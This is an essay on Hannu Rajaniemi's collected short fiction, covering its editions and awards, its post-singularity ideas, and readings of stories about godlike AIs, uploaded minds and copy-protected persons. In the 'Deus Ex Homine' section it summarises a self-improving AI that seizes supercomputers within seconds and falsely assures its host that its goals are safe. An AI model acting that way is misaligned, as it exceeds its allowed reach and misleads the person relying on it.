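# Hannu Rajaniemi's Collected Fiction (2015): its stories of AI, uploads and life after the singularity

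## The book, its author and the ideas it assumes

*Hannu Rajaniemi: Collected Fiction* is a book of science fiction and fantasy stories by a Finnish novelist who trained as a mathematical physicist. Tachyon, a small San Francisco press, published it in May 2015. Gollancz, the London publisher of Rajaniemi's novels, issued it in 2016 as *Invisible Planets: Collected Fiction*. About a third of the stories take place after people have lost control of the technology they made. In these stories, human minds run as software, a few people have godlike powers, and an intelligent ship prepares to leave its galaxy. The rest of the book includes near-future adventure, Finnish folklore, ghosts, horror and romance.

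Rajaniemi's novels have a reputation for being hard to follow without some knowledge of physics. Halpern (2015), the book's editor, thought the stories were easier and promised that readers would not need to know string theory to enjoy them. Readers do need to know a few ideas that Rajaniemi seldom explains, such as the singularity and the uploaded mind.

### Editions and contents

Sources describing this same book disagree about how many stories it holds. The contents list from Tachyon Publications has twenty-one lines: seventeen ordinary short stories, two experimental pieces at the end, and a short introduction to each of those two. Hachette UK, on its page for *Invisible Planets*, advertises seventeen stories, counting only the ordinary ones. Halpern included the experiments and wrote of "19 stories, sort of". Tachyon Publications' *Tachyon 2015 preview* lists the same nineteen pieces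 without the introductions.

The first of the experiments, "Snow White Is Dead", is a printed result of what Rajaniemi calls neurofiction, in which a story's course depends on the reader's measured brain activity. The second, "Unused Tomorrows and Other Stories", is a set of microfictions of 140 characters each, then the limit for a Twitter post. Rajaniemi wrote them in August 2008 as "Twitterer-in-Residence" at the arts organisation New Media Scotland.

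The collection is about 80,000 words long. Tachyon printed 2,000 copies of the hardback, and Halpern warned readers to order quickly because that year's World Science Fiction Convention alone had more than 8,000 members. Gollancz published its edition in paperback, with a cheaper printing in March 2017.

Halpern names three stories as new to the book: "Ghost Dogs", "The Haunting of Apollo A7LB" and "Skywalker of Earth". Goodreads dates "Ghost Dogs" to 2014, but Halpern, as the book's editor, is the more reliable source. Among the oldest stories are those from *Worlds of Birth and Death*, a 2006 booklet. SF Encyclopedia's *Rajaniemi, Hannu* describes them as fantasies in which modern people in mental trouble meet figures from northern myth. They have nothing to do with machine minds, so the collection includes tales of water spirits and curses alongside its AI stories.

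### First publication and awards

Six stories contain most of the book's material on AI, digital persons and posthumans. The table gives each story's first publication and best award result. Most of these details come from *Hannu Rajaniemi Titles*, a list in the Science Fiction Awards Database, which is kept by the foundation behind the trade magazine *Locus*.

| Story | First publication | Best award result |
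|---|---|---|
| "Deus Ex Homine" | *Nova Scotia: New Scottish Speculative Fiction*, 2005 | None listed |
| "His Master's Voice" | *Interzone* 218, October 2008 | Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award 2009, shortlist |
| "Elegy for a Young Elk" | *Subterranean Online*, Spring 2010 (in Finnish: *Portti*, 2007) | Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Award 2011, winner, short form |
| "The Server and the Dragon" | *Engineering Infinity*, 2011 (ebook 2010) | *Locus* readers' poll 2012, 23rd |
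| "Tyche and the Ants" | *Edge of Infinity*, 2012 | *Locus* readers' poll 2013, 14th |
| "Invisible Planets" | *Reach for Infinity*, 2014 | *Locus* readers' poll 2015, 9th |

The last three come from a single series of anthologies under one editor, Jonathan Strahan.

Some databases make the award record look better than it is. Neither *Elegy for a Young Elk* nor *The Server and the Dragon* was a finalist for the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, but Author Wars lists a "Nomination" for each, which most readers will take to mean that it was. In Hugo voting, members of the World Science Fiction Convention first send in nominations, and the works with the most go on to a final ballot.

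"Elegy" missed the final ballot for the short story Hugo by one nomination, according to the Hugo Awards' *2011 Hugo Final Voting Results* (2011). Of the 515 people who sent in nominations in the category, 25 named "Elegy". That was 4.85 per cent, and the rules then required 5 per cent, so the ballot had four stories instead of the usual five. "Elegy" had the most nominations of the stories that missed. Mary Robinette Kowal's "For Want of a Nail", which got in with 29 nominations, won the award.

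"The Server and the Dragon" did less well. It is not among the five finalists in the Hugo Awards' *2012 Hugo Awards* (2012). Dreaming About Other Worlds' *2012 Hugo Award Longlist* (2016), which a fan compiled from the official statistics, lists it only among the nominees that did not become finalists.

Author Wars' *Collected Fiction* credits the book with a *Locus* "Nomination" for best collection, but the five finalists that Locus (2016) announced were books by Gregory Benford, Neil Gaiman, Nancy Kress, Tanith Lee and China Miéville. Tachyon claims only that *Locus* put the collection on its recommended reading list for 2015, which is probably right.

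A jury of three academics, rather than a popular vote, gave "Elegy" the only outright win among the six. The award was for fiction translated into English, and Rajaniemi had translated the story himself. Lowe (2011), in *2011 Science Fiction & Fantasy Translation Awards*, reprinted the citation, which praised the story's hints of "a technological apotheosis that has refashioned real and virtual worlds". The jury meant "apotheosis", which is the act of becoming a god, almost literally.

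Reprints are at least as good a measure of the stories' standing as prizes. Gardner Dozois reprinted four of the six in *The Year's Best Science Fiction*, for decades the field's main annual anthology. James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel included "The Server and the Dragon" in *Digital Rapture: The Singularity Anthology* (2012), classing it as singularity fiction three years before the collection came out. "His Master's Voice" was reprinted in *Pwning Tomorrow*, a free anthology from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

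### The author

Rajaniemi was born in Ylivieska, Finland, in 1978 and took his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh. Some sources list his subject as mathematical physics and others as string theory, a branch of mathematical physics that attempts to describe all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings.

Rajaniemi began to write seriously in Edinburgh in 2002, during his doctorate, as a member of a group called Writers Bloc. Charles Stross, who was already writing fiction about the singularity, was also a member. In SciFiNow's *Hannu Rajaniemi*, an interview from the time of his first novel, Rajaniemi recalled with approval that the group offered "quite a harsh level of criticism". He also thought that writing in a second language helped, because he could look at plot and dialogue with more detachment than in Finnish. He wrote "Deus Ex Homine" during these years. The story led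 him to an agent, John Jarrold, and eventually to a three-book contract with Gollancz, which Jarrold secured with one chapter.

Those three books are the Jean le Flambeur novels: *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). They follow a gentleman thief through a far-future solar system ruled by AIs and godlike beings. The novels established Rajaniemi's reputation, and interviewers usually want to discuss them.

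He also founded ThinkTank Maths with Sam Halliday, who had likewise tired of working on string theory. The company solved mathematical problems for clients such as the European Space Agency and the UK Ministry of Defence. By August 2014 he was working at Helix Nanotechnologies, or HelixNano, a biotechnology start-up he co-founded. The Foresight Institute's podcast *Existential Hope* describes its product as a platform for mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. All six stories in the table had been published, or were about to be, by the time his biographies mention HelixNano. For most of the years in which he wrote them, he was a student or a consulting mathematician rather than a biotechnology executive.

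### The ideas the stories take for granted

The *singularity* is a supposed point at which technology changes the world faster than unaided people can follow. In the usual account, engineers build an AI slightly better than they are at designing AIs. It designs a better one, which designs a better one still. If each round takes less time than the last, a great deal changes in a short time, and the people who started the process can no longer predict it. People disagree about whether anything like this will happen. In Rajaniemi's fiction, the singularity is generally part of the background, and the plot is about whoever is left.

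A *posthuman* is a being that began as a human, or descends from humans, and has a greatly altered mind or body. The word covers everything from a soldier with machinery in her head to a city-sized being that was once human.

An *upload* is a human mind copied into a computer and run there. The idea assumes that a mind depends on how the brain's parts are arranged and how they interact, not on what they are made of. If so, a computer could use a sufficiently detailed scan of a brain to carry on the same activity, with the same memories and temperament. Nobody has done this with a person, and philosophers disagree about whether the result would be conscious. Uploads and their copies are *digital persons*, people whose minds exist wholly or partly as data. The stories also include *machine minds*, which run on machines but were never human.

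An *uplifted animal* is one that technology has made at least as intelligent as a human. "Elegy for a Young Elk" has many of them. In the blog discussion *Short Story Club*, Orzel mentions the hero's best friend, a talking bear, and the squirrels that try to pick the locks on his house.

Uploading is the most philosophically troublesome of these ideas because data can be copied. Replacing a phone is a harmless example. When the shop transfers everything to the new phone, both phones briefly hold the same photographs, messages and alarm settings. The owner then wipes the old one without asking which is real.

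If a woman with a husband and a mortgage is copied on Tuesday morning, there are two of her, and both remember the wedding and signing for the loan. By evening they have had different days and are no longer quite alike. If she is her memories and character, each has an equally good claim to be the wife and the borrower. If she is one continuous living body, the copy is a new person with someone else's memories. The problem is worst when somebody proposes to erase the original. On the first view, little may be lost if the copying was recent, but the woman about to be erased is unlikely to find that persuasive. The law has no settled answer, since it has always been able to assume that each person has one body. Rajaniemi's "His Master's Voice" is built on a society that has had to write laws for such cases.

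### What Rajaniemi has said about these ideas

His fullest published remarks are in a Locus interview from November 2014, six months before the collection came out. He dated his interest in "post-singularity, posthuman ideas" to around the time he first moved to Edinburgh, and explained how it turned into a novel. He had read Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Axelrod found that when the same players meet repeatedly, some cooperative strategies come out ahead. Rajaniemi imagined a prison that used this to reform its inmates by making them play an enormous number of rounds. He wanted a likeable inmate, so he went back to Arsène Lupin, the gentleman burglar of Maurice Leblanc's novels. Lupin changes identity so often that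 Rajaniemi came to see him as a sort of posthuman. He wondered what such changes would be like "when you can edit your memories and change yourself at a ...".

All of that is about the Flambeur novels. It is relevant to the stories only because "Deus Ex Homine" dates from the same Edinburgh years and presumably reflects the same enthusiasm.

Rajaniemi also says in the interview that he wanted something for a thief to steal in a society of plenty, and chose quantum information for the novels because a theorem of quantum mechanics forbids anyone to make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. (Quantum processes are linear, so a device that correctly copied each of two distinct states would turn a combination of them into an entangled pair instead of two separate copies.) The treasure in the novels therefore can't be copied, whereas the trouble in the short story "His Master's Voice" comes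 from a mind that is too easy to copy.

He also told *Locus* that he had always wanted to write about life after a collapse, and disliked how quickly other writers' survivors turn to cannibalism. He called that "a betrayal of the reality of the world and what human beings can do". He was discussing a book he was then trying to write, and spoke as if he had yet to write a story of this kind, so his remarks may not apply to "Elegy for a Young Elk", which Orzel had placed in the "posthuman post-apocalypse genre". The only story in the collection that he plainly refers to in the interview is "the spacesuit story", evidently "The Haunting of Apollo A7LB", which he says grew out of historical research.

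The SciFiNow interview of about 2010 is the more useful source on whether any of this is a forecast. Rajaniemi said it is "hard for a sci-fi writer these days to be a futurist", because technology now changes too fast to see far ahead. According to the interviewer, he thought the genre can show alternative futures, or hold up a funhouse mirror to the present by pushing a current trend to its extreme. His example, a city designed around privacy, came from the novel he was promoting. But the claim is about science fiction in general, and he had already published three of the six stories, so it is fair to apply it to the stories too.

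Two later appearances mainly concern his novels. In *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy*, Danaylov (2014) talked with him for over ninety minutes in August 2014 and raised the singularity and transhumanism, the movement that favours remaking human beings with technology. Danaylov introduced him as a fellow alumnus of Singularity University, a Californian teaching organisation named after the singularity. In *The Spirit Singularity*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco in July 2018, Rajaniemi (2018) described the late Victorian scientists who tried to map the afterlife and asked what we can learn from their obsessions about "today's fascination with intelligent machines and immortality". The talk was tied to his novel *Summerland*, in which the British and Soviet secret services both have agents among the dead.

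## People who become gods: "Deus Ex Homine" and "Elegy for a Young Elk"

The title of the book's first story, "Deus Ex Homine", is Latin for "god out of a man" and a play on *deus ex machina*. Jukka, the narrator, is a young Finn who was once a god and is now more or less an ordinary man again. Kosonen, the hero of "Elegy for a Young Elk", never became a god, but his former wife and his son became something close to one.

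### The godplague

The godplague is a self-improving AI that attaches itself to a person. In the text published by Hachette UK, Jukka calls it "volition-bonding, recursively self-improving and self-replicating". "Volition-bonding" means that it takes its host's will as its goal. Its power to carry out that will keeps growing as it improves itself, and because it replicates, other people can catch it. It settles in the machinery around its host. At his height, Jukka had a liquid metal body, an external brain, clouds of utility fog (tiny robots that can take on any shape) and an AI "slaved to my volition".

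The godplague grew out of an attempt to build a safe AI. Some young programmers made a superhuman AI called the Fish, which now protects what is left of ordinary life. The name is a geek joke, short for "Fish Is Super Human" or, in another version, "Friendly SuperHuman Intelligence". Jukka overhears a student complaining about the "collective volition thing" behind the Fish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, had used the phrase "collective volition" in 2004 for a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The godplague instead serves one person's wishes just as they are.

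When the Fish's source code came out, hackers everywhere tinkered with it, and Jukka got his own version to run. He believed he had given it foolproof goals, so that it would turn him into a comic-book god and harm nobody else. "Or so it told me," he adds. Within about thirty seconds it had taken over the supercomputers of the Helsinki University of Technology. Before anyone was permanently dead, the Fish stepped in and burned the AI out of him, along with many of his memories. Afterwards he could not read other people's feelings. A starfish-shaped device on the back of his head, which he calls a symbiote, now reads them for him and whispers the results. It also constantly searches his brain for traces of what he used to be.

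### Jukka and Aileen

The story begins when Jukka's former girlfriend, Aileen, comes home to her family in a Scottish fishing village on her first weekend leave from the Deicide Corps, whose soldiers kill people the godplague has turned into gods. She arrives inside the chest of a glass-skinned flying machine called an angel. Over dinner her stepfather, Craig, makes light of the war, which he thinks is fought by "machines and nerds". Jukka answers with a version of the gun lobby's slogan: "Recursively self-optimising AIs don't kill people. Killer cyborgs kill people."

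Aileen's reply shows what is wrong with the slogan's claim that the host is to blame. Some of the hosts she has fought were babies, who want food, sleep and an end to pain, and the godplague gives them all of it. Her unit met a visibly pregnant woman searching for her lost baby. The angel detected a wormhole in the woman's belly, with the baby in a little universe of its own.

A baby has no malice and no idea that other people have lives. It has never had to weigh its wants against each other, because adults have decided which ones to satisfy. The godplague ends the adults' control and gives the baby unlimited means to get what it wants, without giving it any judgement. Jukka, unlike the babies, was old enough to take precautions. But he had only the program's assurance that they worked, and it acted far too quickly for him to discover a failure and change his mind.

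This argument has limits, because Rajaniemi decides what happens to his gods and mostly shows the disasters. The students in the cafeteria where Jukka met Aileen talk about "cool" gods who don't become unstable. Jukka tells them the broadcast they are watching is fake, so the story leaves open whether such gods exist. It makes a better case against granting wishes immediately than against using such power at all.

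Life under the Fish is not altogether attractive either. Aileen says it keeps the worst of the war off people's screens. When she left Jukka without an explanation, he wanted the godplague back so that he could be above love and pain. He thinks he then tried to jump from a window three hundred metres up, but the Fish in the walls and the glass stopped him. The symbiote put him to sleep, and again whenever he woke and began breaking things. Jukka calls this "a lovingly cruel world", and he resents being kept alive by a machine that overruled what he wanted at that moment.

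He has never known why she left. She vanished for two nights, came back on the third morning to collect her things, and would say nothing more, while the symbiote whispered that she felt hate. During her leave, he asks whether she went to war because she was so angry with him that she had to kill things like his former self. She denies it and takes him to the beach to skip stones. There she asks if he remembers what she told Craig about the babies, and confesses that she had a baby before she left him. The war she has been describing at dinner therefore involves her own family. One reader on LibraryThing, a self-described fan, found the ending "feel-good", though the story does not seem to be heading that way at this point.

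### Kosonen's errand

"Elegy for a Young Elk" also sends a man to deal with a child and a former partner, but it is more like a fairy tale. Kosonen, once a poet, lives in the forest with Otso, a talking bear who shares his name with the great bear spirit of Finnish myth. Most of humanity has gone. Kosonen calls the posthumans the sky-people, and Orzel says they are presumably in orbit. A plague has turned most of the machines they left behind into killers. Kosonen can no longer write. In lines a LibraryThing reviewer quotes, he supposes there is no point in being a poet because the sky-people have already written all the poems in the world, but then decides that "that was not the point".

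His former wife, Marja, arrives from the sky in a body like a glass sculpture. She describes herself as "a partial, but a faithful one", so she is apparently a reduced copy of the real Marja. Geek Chocolate's review of *Invisible Planets* raises the possibility that she is the plague god in disguise. She tells Kosonen that something has fallen into the nearby city and asks him to fetch it. She gives him back his words and a nanoseed, a device so complicated that it looks like a child's toy. When he speaks poetry to it, it makes things. He uses it once before the end of the story, with a poem about a train.

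A firewall shuts the city off from the outside world. Behind it, Kosonen finds buildings with faces that eat people, cats with sapphire eyes, exploding pigeons and a monstrous car whose windshield deflects his crossbow bolt. Esa, his son with Marja, lives in the cathedral and rules the city. The plague has given Esa enormous power but very little control over it. He tells his father, "You think a thought, and things break." "Deus Ex Homine" has the same problem of control, but here even a passing thought can cause damage.

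Esa has a companion, Säde, whose name is Finnish for "ray". The sky-people made her, and she lives in many quantum realities at once. She is what Marja really wants Kosonen to bring back. The LibraryThing reviewer also quotes Esa's description of her, though under the title of a different story. Esa says that she thinks in qubits, the units of quantum information, and that this is the world where she wants to be, with him.

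Esa and Säde can't get through the firewall, and it is killing them. They turn themselves into information and hide inside Kosonen's body, and he carries them out as a poem he must hold on to. Back in the woods, he digs a hole in the half-frozen peat with his bare hands, plants the nanoseed under a tree stump and speaks the poem, which frees them. Marja winks at Kosonen, and the city is destroyed. The LibraryThing fan remembered an elk with logic gates in its antlers and a release into the snow.

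### What the firewall lets through

Mike Johnstone, who wrote the longest analysis of "Elegy" when the Short Story Club, an online reading group, discussed it in 2010, says that only something fully human can leave the city. This rule gives Kosonen an ability that the gods lack. It also implies a strict definition of a human being. Esa was born to human parents, grew up as their son, and still loves his companion and talks to his father, but he doesn't qualify because of what he has become.

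The firewall evidently checks a person's body, not where the person came from. Kosonen's body is unaltered, so he can pass through carrying Esa, a plague god, and Säde, a quantum being who was never human. If a person is a pattern of information, three people go through the firewall, although its check in effect treats them as one. No character settles which count is right, but the ending depends on there being three, because otherwise Kosonen has saved nobody.

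Orzel noticed a passing reference to the quantum theorem that forbids perfect copying, which Rajaniemi also used in his novels. If the theorem applies to Säde, it may explain why the sky-people had to get the original out instead of making another of her. This is an inference, and the rescue of Esa does not depend on it.

### Did Marja plan it?

The club's members mostly liked the story but disagreed about what had happened in it. Niall Harrison, the host, began with two professional reviewers who were similarly divided. Gardner Dozois thought it had enough ideas "to fuel a 400-page novel". Lois Tilton saw neat images and a fragmentary story about a father's guilt, set in a world she found "not very explicable".

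Most of those who commented on the plot thought that Marja had arranged it all. Her lost object is in the city where her son is trapped, she sends only his father to get it, and the tool she provides is exactly what he needs at the end. Harrison thought that the wink made her plan plain. Another member, SF Strangelove, agreed that she had planned it but found the wink a false note because readers had already understood. In his own review, Orzel had written that the errand ends differently from what was "presumably intended". His reading is compatible with the majority's if the sky-people wanted their property back while Marja wanted her son out, and one member suggested that she had acted without the others.

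A member called Martin questioned why Marja, who has left human life behind, would go to such trouble to reconcile her former husband with their son. Somebody replied that the point of the story is that family ties persist when so much else has changed. The text gives that reply some support, since Marja comes in person, or at least as a partial copy, and tells Kosonen that the sky-people could have sent Mickey Mouse.

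The last commenter proposed a darker version, in which the sky-people wanted to neutralise Esa as the source of the plague, and Marja would not let them destroy him. She made Säde as bait, knowing that Esa would give up the city for her, and had Kosonen bring them out in a harmless form. The city could then be destroyed, along with any ordinary inhabitants. This explains more of the plot than a simple rescue does, including the destruction at the end. But nothing that the club quoted from the story shows Marja creating a person as a lure. It is safer to conclude that she planned the escape, and to leave the origin of Säde's romance open.

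### The firewall and the charge of cheating

Marja's plan requires Kosonen only if she cannot enter the city herself. Evan, another member, found it absurd that she couldn't, because he assumed the posthumans had built the firewall and should be able to get through it. He added that if the whole affair was a ploy, Kosonen should notice and feel used, but he never does. Pam Philips answered that nobody knows who built the firewall. An earlier civilisation might have been trying to purge itself of runaway technology, or somebody might have expelled the sky-people from Earth and kept them from returning. Either explanation would remove Evan's objection, but both are guesses. Rajaniemi leaves the question unanswered, and Evan is right that this weakens a plot that depends on the firewall.

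Matt Hilliard called Esa's escape "an enormous cop out", arguing that if the firewall was so easy to fool, Esa could have left long before. He would have preferred Esa to die in the city and his father to use an epic poem to make something like Esa out of the nanoseed. That ending would suit the title, since an elegy is normally a poem for the dead.

Johnstone thought Rajaniemi had prepared the ending carefully. Johnstone's reading starts from the Greek root of "poet", which means "maker". Kosonen makes things by speaking to the nanoseed, and Esa, in the city, makes worlds out of words and images. The plague is the same power gone wrong, breaking things instead of making them. When father and son escape through a poem, they do together and on purpose what Esa had been doing helplessly. Johnstone saw this only on a second reading, when the story "really clicked", and Philips had the same experience.

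This explains why the escape takes the form of a poem, but not why the firewall fails to detect one, which was Hilliard's question. Harrison's simpler answer was that Kosonen is new to the situation. Esa needed an unaltered human body to hide in, and the city may not have had one. Pera, the inhabitant Kosonen meets there, has a handshake like "a glove filled with powdered glass", with jagged things under the skin. He would presumably have failed the test too. The escape is therefore less of a cheat than Hilliard thought, though Rajaniemi could have explained it in a sentence or two.

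The disagreement was partly about what kind of story this is. Dozois saw its density of ideas as its great strength, and Rajaniemi was already known for hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science. Harrison called "Elegy" "about as hard as chalk". He thought the universe in hard science fiction should obey rules that do not depend on people, and this one is "subject to whim". Strahan, who edited the issue of *Subterranean* in which it appeared, had set out to make the issue "very hard SF" but said that it drifted a long way from that. Readers who expect fixed rules will side with Hilliard. But the story is about a plague that obeys thoughts, so a universe subject to whim is fairly close to its subject.

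### Säde's silence and Kosonen's choice

Karen Burnham thought Säde was the most interesting idea in the story and regretted that she is the only character without a voice. SF Strangelove pointed out that when Kosonen speaks to her, Esa answers. Orzel, a physicist, replied that such a being works well as the object of a quest but would probably disappoint as a central character. He may be right about the difficulty, but Rajaniemi could have given her a few lines of speech without showing her whole mind. Her silence also matters to the plot, because readers have only Esa's word that she wants to stay with him, and he is hardly a neutral witness. The last commenter compared her, with a sigh, to the biblical woman created for a man's enjoyment.

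Philips considered "Elegy" one of the few stories of life after the singularity to make "a good case for being an unmodified human". Others, in her experience, simply assume it. The story's best reason for staying human is in Kosonen's thoughts about poetry. The sky-people may have written every poem already, but he still wants to write his own because he values the act of writing, and no improvement in someone else's abilities can take that away. This supports Kosonen's choice, but it doesn't give Marja a reason to regret hers. His ability to cross the firewall is a more obvious reason but a weak one, because it depends on a barrier that somebody happened to build. His power over the nanoseed is not much better, since Marja gave it to him.

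### One world or two?

Reviewers tend to group the stories together. Green Man Review's *Hannu Rajaniemi's Collected Fiction* refers to "stories of a 'god plague'". Geek Chocolate noted that both involve a family member whose upgrades "went wild", and Evan told the club that "Elegy" is stronger for anyone who has read "Deus Ex Homine". The stories also resemble each other in smaller ways. Jukka's Scotland, for example, has a "Hadrian's Firewall", and the plague is worst north of it.

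But none of these readers reports any sign in "Elegy" of the Fish, the angels or the Deicide Corps, which dominate life in "Deus Ex Homine", and Jukka doesn't mention the sky-people when he describes his world. "Elegy" could take place later in the same history, after the Fish has lost or left. The two stories certainly share the idea of an infection that turns thoughts into events, but there is little evidence that they share a setting.

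## Copied persons and machine minds: four stories

The godplague changes Jukka and Esa, but each remains one person. The master in "His Master's Voice" becomes several people, and a company claims to own them. "Topsight" is about a smaller remnant of a person, the data a dead young woman left online. The central characters of "The Server and the Dragon" and "Invisible Planets" are machine minds.

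### A crime on an oil rig

The narrator of "His Master's Voice" is a dog. His master, Shimoda Takeshi, lives with him and a cat on an old oil rig, which Takeshi has bought and considers a sovereign state. A creature called the Small Animal teaches the dog and the cat in their dreams, making them more intelligent. One day the dog comes back to the cabin and finds two masters. The new one, whom the dog calls "the wrong master", smells almost right but is younger and slimmer.

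In the text EFF published, the newcomer explains during a quarrel how he was made. Takeshi used a genetic algorithm, a program that produces many variants and selects the best. It made ten thousand versions of Takeshi with random changes and looked for those closest to a son he could love. When the computer ran out of capacity, Takeshi printed a body for the result. Nobody says what happened to the other versions, though each was presumably a mind much like Takeshi's.

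Takeshi says he did it because "someone has to show them we own ourselves". The son asks whether that means Takeshi owns him. Takeshi says of course not, but the story leaves the question open. The quarrel ends when the son says Takeshi should have made himself a woman, and Takeshi hits him.

### One copy per person

The Small Animal later explains to the dog why this was a crime. The company VecTech had invented a way to record a mind and run it in a machine or a new body. Some people copied themselves again and again, until there were mad dead minds in every device. Other people feared them and called them "plurals". The Small Animal asks the dog to imagine a thousand dogs on the rig and only one ball. Lawmakers therefore allowed only one copy per person, and VecTech added watermarks to people's minds to stop them from making more.

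A watermark is a hidden pattern in a file that can show who owns the file. Digital rights management, or DRM, is software that controls what people can do with a file they have bought, such as whether an ebook can be opened on a friend's device. Once a mind is data, a company can apply both methods to it.

Takeshi learned how to erase the watermarks, which allowed him to make a son. But the son is an illegal copy through no fault of his own, and he reports Takeshi to VecTech. "Why should I suffer?" he asks. VecTech's "lawbots" break the rig's constitution in ten seconds, and the company takes over the rig. A judge from WIPO, in reality the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, condemns Takeshi to 314 years in "the slow zone". As the wronged party, VecTech has the right to carry out the sentence. One of its machines cuts off Takeshi's head, which goes to a necropolis in Antarctica,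 and the son leaves with the company.

EFF's introduction to its anthology groups the story with others about digital augmentation. The master, Takeshi, made an unauthorised copy of a mind, which is an offence even though the mind was his own. This is closer to piracy than to playing around with forbidden biotechnology, which is how the introduction describes it.

The one-copy law does address a real problem. In the Fast City, where the pets later settle, each skyscraper houses a billion "lilliputs", whose minds run on computers smaller than a fingertip because they can't afford anything bigger. Geek Chocolate took the story to imply that immortality usually brings poverty, and unlimited copying would surely make the crowding worse. But a limit on copies doesn't require a company to own anybody's mind. At the pets' great concert, the son, who now works for VecTech, freezes the audience through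 back doors in the hardware they run on and explains that this, too, is digital rights management. The power that the company acquired to prevent second copies also lets it stop a person's only copy.

### Which one is the master?

The dog and the cat spend five years becoming famous performers in order to rescue Takeshi. They steal his head from the necropolis, scan it and turn the scan into music. The dog reasons that VecTech owns Takeshi's mind, but "we own the music". The animals play it aboard an airship to an enormous audience. As people listen, they also download software that bombards the judges with demands for Takeshi's return.

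VecTech stops the attack by freezing the audience, and the son comes forward to tell the dog that the plan has failed. The dog replies that the concert was only a diversion. The cat then beheads the son, because the dog needs his brain to complete the scan.

By the end there have been at least six versions of Takeshi.

| Version | How the pets treat it |
|---|---|
| The man on the rig | As their master and, for the dog, a god |
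| The other variants in the computer | They never meet them |
| The son | As an impostor, although the dog feels an urge to obey him |
| The head in the necropolis | As something to rescue, but "not the Master, not yet" |
| The music | As a form of him that VecTech does not own |
| The mind assembled from the head and the son's brain | As the master, "for real this time" |

Even the man on the rig may be a copy. In a passage about people who die and come back as copies, the Small Animal says that Takeshi was one of the first, long ago. The dog never knew an earlier version and shows no interest in one.

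If a person is a continuous living body, the head is all that remains of Takeshi, and the dog destroys it during the rescue, before the concert begins. The scanner takes the head apart as it reads it, and the dog retreats into virtual reality when the scanner starts on the face.

If a person is his memories and character, the scan may save Takeshi. But the son shares many of those memories. He remembers the dog, and when he asks why Takeshi made him, Takeshi replies that the son already knows. He even voices Takeshi's doubts. The algorithm has changed his character by an unspecified amount, but he still has some claim to be Takeshi, which the pets ignore.

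The final version is even harder to classify, because it comes partly from Takeshi and partly from his son, the altered copy who betrayed him. The dog can't remove the watermarks from the scan, so he replaces the marked parts with parts of the son's brain, which are presumably clean because Takeshi had erased the marks before making him. The two patterns fit together, and the dog hears his master's voice in the resulting mind. He sends it off as a beam of neutrinos, apparently to join the plurals who escaped into space.

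Neither philosophical view explains all of the pets' choices. They are loyal to the man who lived with them on the rig, and they accept whatever brings him back most completely. That test is reasonable for a dog, but a court would struggle to apply it, because someone else who had known Takeshi might have preferred the son.

### What the dog's loyalty adds

The story takes its title from a famous painting of a dog named Nipper listening to a gramophone. The painting became the trademark of the record company HMV. Blue Book Balloon's review of the collection (2015) noted that Rajaniemi's dog has a musical career and a name to match. According to the popular story about the painting, Nipper is listening to the voice of his dead owner. Rajaniemi's dog instead treats the recording as a means of getting his owner back.

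Before the cat attacks, the son offers the pets a way out. He calls their devotion an "atavistic sense of animal loyalty" and asks why they would throw away everything they have achieved. The son's smell makes the dog want to lie down and bare his throat. This instinct favours the son, but the dog resists it and stays on his feet for the sake of a particular man he remembers.

The dog's loyalty also makes him an unreliable witness. Readers see Takeshi only through an animal that Takeshi made to love him. The son calls the dog "a living childhood memory", which suggests that Takeshi modelled him on a dog he had as a boy. Takeshi created two companions for himself, but only the dog was content to be one.

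The son therefore has a better case than the dog admits. He didn't ask to be made, and his existence was illegal. He promised Takeshi he would look after the animals, and says they are still alive because of that promise. He ends up being used for spare parts. If people own themselves, as Takeshi maintained, the son owned his brain, and the pets had no more right to it than VecTech had to Takeshi's.

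The dog mentions another copied person only in passing. The pilot of the aircraft that carries the stolen head away is an illegal copy of a fighter ace, with a "lobotomised" mind. The dog uses one mutilated copy as equipment while he rescues another. He is fighting for his master and has no general objection to the way his world treats digital persons.

### "Topsight" and the data of the dead

A person can leave a great deal of data behind without a brain scan. "Topsight" opens with four people setting out to "bring back Bibi's soul" on the night before one of them, Kuovi, is due to fly home. Bibi was their friend, and readers on LibraryThing describe her death as suspicious, possibly an accident or a murder, with clues in an unusual online environment. Yzabel (2015), in *Collected Fiction by Hannu Rajaniemi*, reads the story as being about what remains of people in the digital world after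 they die.

Geek Chocolate calls these remains "the continuing fingerprint of online profiles", which is a better description than "soul". A profile may record what someone said, whom she knew and what she liked, but it doesn't contain the mental activity behind them, so it can't make new decisions. An upload could make them if uploading works as Rajaniemi's fiction assumes.

The mystery also makes more sense if the data is not Bibi, because otherwise her friends could ask her how she died. One LibraryThing reader thought the story showed that a dead girl can go on changing the world, but a dead person's letters or will can do that too. Bibi's friends treat what she left as worth recovering, and they can do so without believing that she has survived.

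### A server alone in space

Reviewers disagree about what the main character of "The Server and the Dragon" is. Shepherd (2015), in *Bookshots*, calls it "a lonely AI-piloted spaceship", Blue Book Balloon calls it a relay beacon, and Geek Chocolate describes a vast intelligence that consumes whole worlds to build itself. Rajaniemi calls it a server in his first sentence, "before it was a Creator and a dragon, the server was alone", so Shepherd has probably confused it with the ship that brought it. Yzabel explains that starships drop these servers into space like seeds to create a network that spans galaxies.

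The other two descriptions are compatible. The server grows from its seed, using planets as building material, until it is what a LibraryThing reader calls "a transformed solar system housing a singular AI". It is meant to be a relay in the network. An ordinary server answers requests from other machines, but this one receives none, even though it is fully built and enormously powerful.

The server wants company. Another LibraryThing reader suggested that the desire for companionship may simply come with intelligence. Rajaniemi may have had that in mind, but the server's job is enough to explain the desire, because its makers designed it to deal with others and then put it where there were none. A mind built for a solitary task might be just as intelligent and happy there. Yzabel mentions that the server begins to question its purpose, as it well might after so long with no chance to fulfil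 it.

Its first remedy is to make a universe. Some physicists have speculated that a small region of space could swell into a separate universe, perhaps cut off from the original. Geek Chocolate saw here the influence of Rajaniemi's training in string theory and the related idea that our universe is a kind of membrane in a space with more dimensions. Shepherd says the server makes its universe "for company", but it evidently still wants a friend, because the dragon's arrival changes everything.

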